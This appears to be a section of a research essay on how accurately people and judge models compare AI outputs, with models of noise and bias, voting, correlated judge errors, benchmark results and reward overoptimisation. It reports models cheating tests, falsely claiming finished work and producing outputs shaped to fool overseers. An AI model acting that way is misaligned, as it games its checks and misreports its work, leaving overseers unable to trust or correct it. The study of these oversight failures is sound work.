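| Margin $m$ | Noise $s$ | Bias $b$ | Comparison accuracy $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 36% |

Without bias, a small margin or a lot of noise brings accuracy close to 50% but never below it. Accuracy falls below 50% when the bias exceeds the margin. A bias that does little harm when the margin is wide can therefore make comparisons wrong more often than right when the margin is narrow. With $s = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, accuracy is 69% for a margin of 1 and 47% for a margin of 0.2.

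The noise can differ between outputs. Thurstone's general law gives each item its own spread and allows the two impressions to be correlated. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he describes three handwriting specimens where the spread of impressions grows by half from each specimen to the next. The gap in excellence between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second, but judges prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both cases. If better outputs are also harder to take in, judges may favor a large improvement no more often than a small one.

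### Five sources of difficulty

An overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge may guess, which adds noise. In *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), evaluators with the broadest expertise had less than half as much irreducible error as the evaluators as a whole, meaning that their judgments were more consistent. Ignorance does more damage when the overseer mistakes a flaw for something normal. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification. All three noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a weakness that would let an attacker insert commands into a database. Three people are too few to count as evidence, but the case shows how an overseer could prefer a polished specification with a security hole to a plain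 one without the hole.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on oversight and concluded that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Models may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer who has never seen a colleague do this may not think to check file names.

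A shortage of time can cause systematic errors when overseers fall back on appearance. Suppose one of two long programs has a single serious flaw, and the overseer has time to read a fifth of each. The overseer finds the flaw 20% of the time and otherwise goes by general impression. If the impression favours neither program, the overseer chooses correctly 60% of the time. If the flawed program makes the better impression and wins 70% of the comparisons where the overseer misses the flaw, accuracy is 44%.

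*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such short runs are probably much easier for overseers to follow than runs that last for days. The paper also reports that two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need.

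Even with enough knowledge and time, an overseer can be unable to separate two outputs of nearly equal quality. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) tested this with pairs of older models, some with very similar summaries and others with summaries that were easy to tell apart. For each text, raters compared five pairs of summaries, each made up of a new summary from each of two models. On 100 news articles, raters picked the same model all five times in only 46% of cases. Coin tosses would do this about 6% of the time, and a rater who favoured one model in 86% of pairs would do it about 47% of the time, so the choices were far from random. Most sets of five choices were inconsistent when the two models' summaries were hardest to tell apart, and consistency rose as the summaries became easier to distinguish.

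Inconsistent choices between two models can all be correct, because either model could have written the better summary in a given pair. Outputs with similar wording can still differ greatly in quality, since changing one sign can ruin a proof. But the difference in quality tends to shrink when both outputs come from the same policy, or when a model is already close to the best possible answer. A wrong choice between two nearly equal outputs does little harm by itself. Such errors do more harm when training depends on many small improvements, or when a slight bias decides most of the close cases.

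**Consequences that appear later or out of sight.** Suppose an overseer compares two designs for a customer database, one of which will fail once the company has ten times as many customers. The overseer can compare only what is visible now. If the worse design looks better by 0.5 but is actually worse by 1, then $b$ is 1.5 and the overseer chooses correctly 36% of the time, as in the table's last row.

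Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has this problem in a severe form. Researchers can't safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they rely on proxies such as tests of honesty. Other sciences have recovered from bad judgment because later results exposed it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But if researchers wrongly judge an AI system to be safe and deploy it, the system may do catastrophic harm before anyone finds the mistake.

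**Outputs shaped to look good.** An output can look better without being better, which raises $b$ directly. If two programs both fail at a task and one comes with a false report of success, an overseer who can't run them will probably prefer that one. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing similar behaviour on impossible coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Training on overseers' choices can favour such outputs, which is the concern of premise 5.

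### Why voting repairs 56% and makes 36% worse

If a correct comparison counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average over many comparisons is $2q-1$, where $q$ is the probability that a comparison is correct. The random variation in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent comparisons, so the number of comparisons needed to distinguish the average from zero grows roughly as $1/(2q-1)^2$.

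Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the constant for a standard statistical test with a 90% chance of detecting the preference:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(q-\frac12)^2} = \frac{10.5}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

The formula gives about 39 labels at 76% accuracy, 325 at 59% and 731 at 56%. Nobody has to judge each pair 731 times, because a reward model combines what it learns from similar pairs. Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random error this way, and have learned to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. At 36% accuracy, the formula gives 134 labels, but these would be strong but misleading evidence that the worse output is better.

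The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, makes the same point about voting. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as voters are added. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches zero.

| Independent overseers | Majority accuracy if each is right 56% of the time | Majority accuracy if each is right 36% of the time |
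|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 36% |
| 11 | 66% | 17% |
| 101 | 89% | 0.2% |

An average accuracy of 56% can conceal a mix of pairs that overseers usually judge correctly and pairs they usually judge incorrectly. Suppose overseers are right 61% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 36% of the time on the rest, which averages to 56%. A majority vote of 101 independent overseers would be right on about 99% of the first group and almost none of the second. Adding more overseers can't raise the majority's overall accuracy above 80%, and the remaining errors would all be on pairs that individual overseers usually get wrong.

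Agreement among overseers therefore doesn't show that they are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is correct when it leads by $d$ votes:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^d}.$$

If ten independent overseers split eight to two, the majority is right 81% of the time when each overseer's chance of being right, $q$, is 56%, but only 3% of the time when $q$ is 36%. In the second case, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which case applies.

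### Errors that overseers share

These calculations assume that overseers err independently, given the pair in front of them. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can weaken or reverse the advantage of a majority vote. If the errors of any two overseers have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ judgments is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

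independent ones. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many overseers vote. Even a tiny correlation matters for close comparisons. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% preference takes 1,051 independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.001 among all of them, no number would be enough, since the limit is 1,000. Lee found almost no such correlation in Chatbot Arena, where people rarely judge the same prompt, but overseers who follow the same instructions on similar tasks may be less independent.

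Judge models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the expected 99.99%. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. The task was classification and the "correct" answer was itself a human vote, but Kohli found a similar lack of independence on a set of preference pairs.

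More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and a majority vote raised accuracy only to 93%. Three equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached 98%. On 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, they averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%, although independent errors would have given about 80%. A three-point difference is small for 300 pairs, and some of the dataset's labels may be wrong, but voting clearly didn't bring the expected gain.

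Adding five smaller and less accurate models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the three-company panel's 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues also show that average correlation can be misleading, because it can fall while the majority becomes less reliable if a subgroup of judges develops a shared weakness.

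### Three conditions for reliable comparisons

More comparisons lead towards ground truth if three conditions hold.

1. **Accuracy is above chance on each kind of pair.** A kind of pair here means a group that the reward model treats alike. High accuracy on common kinds can't make up for accuracy below 50% on a rare one, because training will learn the wrong order for the rare kind.
2. **Errors are neither shared across overseers nor tied to features that the policy can change.** Shared errors survive voting. Errors tied to a feature such as an assertive tone become more common if the policy produces more of that feature.
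3. **Developers can detect when either of the first two conditions fails.** If 64% of overseers choose A, then A may be better and overseers 64% accurate, or A may be worse and overseers 36% accurate. More votes of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, so developers need information from elsewhere.

The second condition matters even when errors are rare. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers the assumption that people answer at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions wrongly. This fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a trained system could steer them towards questions almost entirely within that 1%. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate on the comparisons that training later produces.

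The five sources of difficulty threaten the conditions in different ways.

| Source of difficulty | Above chance on each kind of pair | Errors not shared or exploitable | Failures detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Fails where a flaw looks normal to a non-expert | Fails if overseers have the same gaps | Fails if no available expert knows better |
| Too little time | Fails if overseers fall back on misleading appearances | Fails if they rely on the same appearances | Usually holds, since developers can allow more time on a sample |
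| Small margin | Fails only if there is also a bias | Not threatened by the margin itself | Holds, but takes many trusted labels |
| Consequences later or out of sight | Fails where visible signs favour the worse output | Fails because overseers see the same signs | Most at risk, since the truth may arrive too late |
| Outputs shaped to look good | Fails once the bias exceeds the margin | Most at risk, since the policy controls the appearance | Fails if the checkers are fooled too |

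Developers can detect a failure most directly by comparing overseers' choices with a small set of trusted answers. By Lee's formula, about 134 trusted pairs of one kind would usually be enough to distinguish 36% accuracy from chance. Checking twenty kinds would take about 2,700 pairs, and developers would have to know which kinds to check. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples per dataset to choose between voting methods. On eight factuality datasets, their procedure chose a plain majority vote every time, so the trusted examples served as a safeguard but didn't improve the vote.

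Trusted answers are hardest to get for the tasks where developers most need them. A commenter on the UK AI Security Institute's post asked how anyone could measure $\epsilon$ for questions with no ground truth. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which can then be used to check ordinary overseers. This helps when ordinary overseers lack time or specialist knowledge, but a larger team may be no better at judging consequences that nobody has seen yet.

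## Measured accuracy of comparisons on hard tasks

Researchers can measure comparison accuracy when they already know which output is better, for example because they planted an error in one or ran both against a test suite. The results for people are mostly old and come from easy questions. The results for judge models are newer and much better, but the best judges mostly compared outputs from models weaker than themselves.

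### People comparing answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct and others had factual or language errors. Half were about 100 words long and half about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand, then 377 crowd workers compared every pair of answers to the same question in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. Twenty "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no particular subject knowledge, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

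Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings. The table converts these into expected win rates for the correct answer, counting a tie as half a win.

| Correct answer compared with | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long answer, one minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Equally long answer, about three minor errors | 58% | 69% | 83% |
| Equally long answer, about three major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
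| Answer twice as long, about three major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% |

The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Crowd workers still only slightly preferred the correct answer when the lengths matched, and they preferred the wrong answer when it was longer.

Some of these choices may reflect a criterion other than accuracy, since Wu and Aji asked which answer was better and a longer one offers more detail. But when they asked about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, GPT-4's judgments improved considerably and the crowd workers' did not. The experts' advantage is hard to interpret. They spent about two minutes on each pair, whereas the crowd workers only had to wait 20 seconds before answering, so the two groups may have differed in time spent as well as education. Each kind of answer also appeared in only about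 33 of the experts' comparisons.

Crowd workers can be close to chance at spotting a wrong fact, but they do much better when the flaw is obvious. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowd workers two outputs at a time and sometimes replaced one with a response to a different request. The workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time.

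Hosking and colleagues also asked workers to mark errors in individual outputs, and compared these with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the researchers had told the model to sound authoritative and fewer when the model sounded unsure. They also reported more factual errors in misplaced responses, although a response can be off topic and still true. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

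The models in that experiment included Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, which are far weaker than current ones. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but their errors may be harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found when judge models checked the work of stronger models.

### Expertise and finding errors

More recent human studies measure related skills instead of comparisons. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to decide whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with training in the subject reached 80.8%. A developer who wants expert comparisons therefore has to test people's expertise, because their own claims may be very weak evidence of it.

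Finding a specific error is hard too. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 error marks made by human annotators and judged only 45.3% of them correct. The figure was 49.5% for marks made by language models, and 56.4% for models that reason before answering. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, their marks scored 0.34 when any shared stretch of text counted, and 0.20 when the error type also had to match. An overseer can choose the better output without locating a flaw, so comparison accuracy could be higher than these figures suggest, but the overseer would then be choosing on some other basis.

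There is some evidence about how people judge answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study, describes evaluators who skimmed for keywords and filled in the gaps in fluent answers, often overlooking contradictions. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people who rated a health chatbot's answers said they found accuracy difficult to judge and were more confident about clarity and relevance. They nevertheless penalised subtle factual errors that two judge models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, tended to overlook. This suggests that people with relevant local knowledge can still catch errors that at least some general-purpose judges miss.

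People also report less confidence in their own checking when problems are harder. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants said they could verify a solution to a simple problem, 68.2% to a difficult one and 59.1% to a complex one. At each level, slightly more people said they could solve the problem than said they could verify a solution. This is the reverse of what Leike's principle predicts, but these were self-assessments that nobody checked for accuracy.

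### How the benchmarks create a right answer

Three benchmarks supply most of the recent figures for judge models, and each creates its wrong outputs differently.

JudgeBench uses questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. According to *FastGuide* (2026), both responses in a pair come from the same model, and one is objectively correct while the other is plausible but wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 350 pairs written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because each pair comes from a single model, a judge can't score well just by recognising the stronger model's style. Pairs used in training often come from a single model too.

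RM-Bench varies quality and style separately. For its 129 chat prompts, the developers created the rejected answers by inserting factual errors into correct answers by GPT-4o, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains. For 228 coding and 529 mathematics prompts, unit tests and known answers determine which answers are correct. The remaining 441 prompts test whether a judge prefers a refusal when a request is harmful and an answer when it only sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. Each prompt comes with three good and three bad answers in different styles, which makes nine pairs. The hard pairs match a plainly written good answer with a more elaborate bad one.

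On most RewardBench 2 items, the judge has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25%. The benchmark's 1,865 items cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and whether a response stays on topic. Scores look low compared with pairwise accuracy because the judge has to rank the right response above all three others. A judge that ranked the right response above each rival 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score 86%.

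The following scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026), published in June.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 73.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 89.8% | 80.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a conventional reward model, while *Skill-RM* gives a judge model written procedures and tools to consult. When the judge also received material specific to each item, such as constraints or the results of a check, it reached 86.0% on RewardBench 2 and 89.7% on JudgeBench.

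*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reported higher scores on JudgeBench, after testing 17 judges on the 350 response pairs written by GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both chose the correct response 93.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 87.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71.7% for GPT-4.1. On a sample of 100 items from RewardBench 2, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% and a small Skywork reward model scored 79.0%. The sample is too small to rank the two, but the strongest judge on problems with a definite answer may not be the strongest on other tasks.

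Accuracy improved greatly in about two years, but these results don't show that judges can supervise models as capable as themselves. GPT-4o scored 59.8% on pairs written by itself or by a contemporary, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% on answers from a model several generations older. The newer judge could probably solve many of the problems itself, and may also have seen some of them in training. JudgeBench was hard for the models that wrote its answers, but for the best current judges it mostly tests whether they can grade answers from weaker models.

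### Verdicts a judge can read and verdicts it has to derive

Li and colleagues also looked at where judges lose accuracy. JEV, one of their judges, returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no reasoning. They compared it with GPT-6 Astra, run at a low reasoning setting, on 9,350 judgments grouped by skill.

| What the judge assesses | JEV's accuracy minus GPT-6 Astra's, in points |
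|---|---|
| Quality of a chat reply | +2.2 |
| Refusal of a harmful request | +2.0 |
| Factual claims, with the evidence supplied | −1.1 |
| Answering a request that only sounds harmful | −1.6 |
| Expert knowledge | −7.0 |
| Code | −12.9 |
| Mathematics | −14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −27.6 |

The two judges are about equally accurate when the text itself shows which output is better, but JEV falls behind when a judge has to work something out first. Within coding alone, both judges were right on 99% to 100% of pairs where the bug was visible in the code, but JEV trailed by 21.4 points on programming problems where the judge had to trace what the program would do. Finding the century-year error in date program A requires the same kind of tracing.

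This may also explain some of the human results. A crowd worker who skims two answers can judge only from the text, and a longer or more confident answer reads better. Li and colleagues did not test people, so the parallel is only suggestive.

On some tasks, the judge has neither visible evidence nor an obvious way to derive the answer. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether each of 200 long general responses contained made-up claims, without giving them any source to check. Half of the responses did, so guessing would score 50%. The judges agreed with the human labels 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the time, while reporting average confidence between 91% and 96%. On summaries that came with the original document, agreement rose to about 69%. The test used individual responses rather than pairs, and some of the labels may be wrong, but a judge that is highly confident in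 nearly random verdicts is a poor overseer.

Wrong labels also make a benchmark less informative about the most accurate judges. On 311 items that at least ten of the other 13 language-model judges got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 Astra both scored 9.6%, but many of those items seem to have questionable labels. A researcher reviewed 26 factuality items on which both judges were marked wrong, and found evidence contradicting the benchmark's label on 24. The gap between the two judges on JudgeBench held up much better under review. When they disagreed there, the review supported GPT-6 Astra on 57 of 69 items and JEV on one.

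### Ranking models by their wins

Developers also use comparisons to rank whole models, as Chatbot Arena does. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested whether such rankings match accuracy, using five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

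Remeli and Hardt had between 10 and 27 models answer each benchmark in free text, with any multiple-choice options removed. They gave a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, two answers to the same question without the true answer, and it chose the one it rated more likely to be correct. They used these choices to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model, then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy.

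On four of the benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. SimpleQA was harder because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was the weakest model in the test and can answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. Its comparisons put 11 of 55 model pairs (20%) in the wrong order, compared with 21 (38.2%) when it instead judged each answer as correct or incorrect.

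Comparing answers wasn't always better than judging them directly. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the two methods performed about equally well. OpenAI's o3, the strongest judge on SimpleQA, did better with direct judging. Three of the four weak judges did better on SimpleQA by comparing. One of these, phi-4, still put about 42% of model pairs in the wrong order, which is close to random. The fourth, gemma-3-27b-it, did better with direct judging by luck. It called 91.3% of attempted answers correct, and the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models.

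In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Yet a ranking built only from those comparisons put just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. The stronger model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than the other model's.

One cause was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself or invents further questions. Less accurate models did this more often. To test whether echo affected the verdict, the researchers took echo-free pairs from BIG-Bench Hard and added repeated text to one answer. The judge, o3, originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when the first answer had the repetition and rose to 81% when the second had it. On pairs where only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect, though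 there were only 108 such pairs in each condition.

### Why training needs more than a correct ranking

A ranking of models can be right even if many of the comparisons behind it are wrong. Suppose one model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and another answers a share $b$, independently. When exactly one answer is correct, the judge picks it with probability $q$. Otherwise the judge tosses a coin. The first model then wins

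$$\frac12 + \left(q-\frac12\right)(a-b)$$

of the comparisons. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$, it wins 54% of them. Half of the comparisons are coin tosses, and in another fifth the judge picks a wrong answer over a right one. By Lee's formula, about 1,600 independent comparisons would usually be enough to show that the first model is better. Remeli and Hardt collected between 5,000 and 115,000 comparisons per benchmark.

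The ranking can be the same even if the judge's errors are systematic rather than random. If the judge is always wrong on 40% of the questions and always right on the rest, $q$ still averages 0.6, and the ranking doesn't change as long as each model is equally accurate on both groups of questions. Averaging over questions hides these systematic errors because every model loses about the same number of wins to them.

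Training doesn't average over questions in this way. If the judge is consistently wrong about 40% of the questions, a reward model that can recognise those questions will learn to prefer the worse answer to each of them.

Training pairs also often come from a single policy, in which case $a = b$ and the formula gives 50% whatever the value of $q$. A perfect judge and a useless one would give the policy the same score but produce very different training data. JudgeBench is the better guide for such pairs because it pairs answers from the same model and counts each verdict separately.

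Echo helps to rank models because weak models happen to produce more of it, but a policy trained on pairs where both answers are wrong could learn to stop cleanly, which is an improvement, without getting any more answers right. Once every model stops cleanly, echo can no longer help show which one is more accurate.

### When the judge is no stronger than the student

In August 2026, Luthra, Jain and colleagues reported much worse results with weak judges in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*. They had small "student" models and larger "teacher" models from the same families classify emails as phishing, spam or benign. They then asked the student to compare its label with the teacher's, shown in both orders, and pick the more accurate one.

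| Judge | Chose the teacher's label | Chose a correct label when there was one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 26% |
| All three together | 22% | 25% |

These figures leave out verdicts that changed with the order of the labels. An accuracy of 25% is far below chance, so voting would make the result worse. Judges like these would rank the student above the other model.

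The design makes this outcome less surprising. The judges received only the email and two labels, with no reasoning, so a student that had already labeled an email harmless had no new evidence for changing its answer. If it simply classifies the email again, it will choose its own label, which is usually wrong when student and teacher disagree. This doesn't explain the result for Qwen-7B, which chose the teacher's label almost half the time and was still mostly wrong.

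The judges in Remeli and Hardt's experiment had more information because they saw written answers, and in most pairs neither answer was their own. These conditions, and the fact that one study measures rankings and the other individual choices, probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Luthra and colleagues used small, older models on one task, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells email security. Their result still applies to an important case where the overseer holds a mistaken belief and one of the outputs agrees with it.

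Luthra and colleagues also had each student compare its own labels with those it produced when it could look up past corrections. Swapping the order of the two labels changed half of the verdicts, and 96% of those by GPT-4.1 nano. When there was a correct label, 48% of the verdicts that stayed the same favoured it. They conclude that a developer who already uses the strongest available model can't rely on a similar model to judge whether a change has improved the first. This conclusion seems too general given the evidence, but it is a reasonable warning about short answers without supporting work.

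### Position, length, style and self-preference

The known biases of judge models vary greatly in size, and the newest models generally show less of them.

The order of the responses has little effect on strong judges. In the tests by Li and colleagues, JEV changed its choice on 95 of 1,850 pairs (about 5%) when the order was reversed. On JudgeBench, its accuracy was 6.4 points higher when the correct response came second, whereas GPT-6 Astra's differed by less than a point. The 96% for GPT-4.1 nano shows how large the effect can be when a weak judge cannot distinguish the better answer.

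Bias toward longer answers was a serious problem in 2023. Wu and Aji's ratings imply that GPT-4 would have preferred a long answer with about three minor errors to a short correct one 65% of the time. JEV showed no such preference on JudgeBench. It chose the longer response in 46% of pairs of unequal length, and the longer response was correct in 50% of them.

Style still misleads some judges. On a sample of RM-Bench, JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% when both answers shared a style to 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. A small Skywork reward model scored 70.6% on the pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, although it was the best of the three at choosing among four responses. Misleading style also made JEV's confident verdicts less reliable: among those given with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was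 more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

The effect can be much larger when the criterion is broad. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's answers to the open-ended questions of Arena-Hard-Auto. In this test, a judge model, here a version of GPT-4o mini, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. They also found that rankings from this kind of test correlated only weakly with benchmarks that have known answers, at 0.40 and 0.51. Remeli and Hardt got much higher correlations, probably in part because they used newer judges and asked specifically which answer was correct.

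Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may favour its own answer because it rates that answer as correct. In Luthra and colleagues' study, student judges chose their own label 78% of the time. Correcting for judges' preference for models from their own family made little difference to Remeli and Hardt's rankings.

### Comparisons that nobody seems to have measured

No study seems to have had people compare current models' outputs on hard tasks with known answers while varying difficulty, expertise and time separately. The human comparisons with planted errors are three years old and use questions chosen to be easy. Other evidence on expertise comes from labelling tasks, and none of these experiments measured how much extra time helped the same people. The JudgeBench and RM-Bench scores reported by *Skill-RM* and by Li and colleagues are all for models, so they don't show how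 people would do on the same pairs.

The obvious missing test of judge models is a version of JudgeBench in which weaker models judge responses from the strongest current models. Remeli and Hardt come closest, but they report the ranking of the models rather than the accuracy of individual choices. They also say that they didn't test models trained to win comparisons, and that their result may not apply to open-ended tasks.

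The need for known answers also limits what the benchmarks cover. Every benchmark described above uses problems that somebody could already check, and most of the outputs take only a few minutes to read. None includes research plans or week-long records of an agent's actions, which overseers will increasingly have to judge. Long mathematical proofs would be one way to get closer to such tasks. A proof checker could establish which of two proofs is valid, and mathematicians could then compare ordinary written versions without seeing the checker's result. Some would have an hour and others a week.

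## What training does with the overseer's errors

The accuracy figures in the previous section describe fixed sets of outputs. Training changes the outputs, and premise 5 requires the comparisons to stay sound throughout. They may not, because any process that favours outputs the overseer rates highly will favour those the overseer overrates as well as good ones.

### Selecting for perceived quality

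Suppose the true quality $q$ of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An overseer perceives this quality plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance $v$. The error belongs to the output, so a second look gives the same result. An output with perceived quality $s$ then has an expected true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+v},$$

because quality accounts for only one part in $1+v$ of the variation in what the overseer perceives. If the overseer compares two outputs drawn at random, the better one wins with probability $\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}$.

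Now suppose a developer generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the one that the overseer rates highest.

| | $v = 1$ | $v = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random pairs | 75% | 60% |
| Apparent gain from keeping the best of 1,000 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| True gain | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Share of the apparent gain that is real | one half | one tenth |
| Accuracy on pairs drawn from the top-rated tenth | 61% | 54% |

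The same overseer is less accurate in the last row than in the first. Outputs in the top-rated tenth all look about equally good, but their true quality still varies a lot. Comparisons therefore get less accurate as the outputs improve, so premise 5 fails even in this mild case. Training still helps, because with normally distributed errors, further selection always raises true quality a little, even if the overseer is right only 60% of the time.

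This changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high rating is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that makes it look better than any output without one. The tricks vary so much in strength that the output with the strongest trick always wins, whatever its true quality. The overseer judges all other outputs perfectly, and so is right on 99.9% of random pairs.

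| Outputs generated | Average true quality of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 |

Among 10,000 outputs, at least one almost certainly contains a trick, and the one the overseer prefers most is no better than an average output. High accuracy on random pairs therefore does not guarantee that a developer can safely select strongly for what the overseer prefers.

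### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the overseer, and its "gold" scores counted as ground truth. Gao and colleagues had it label 100,000 pairs, fitted other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the labels, and optimised policies against those. They did this in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

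$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

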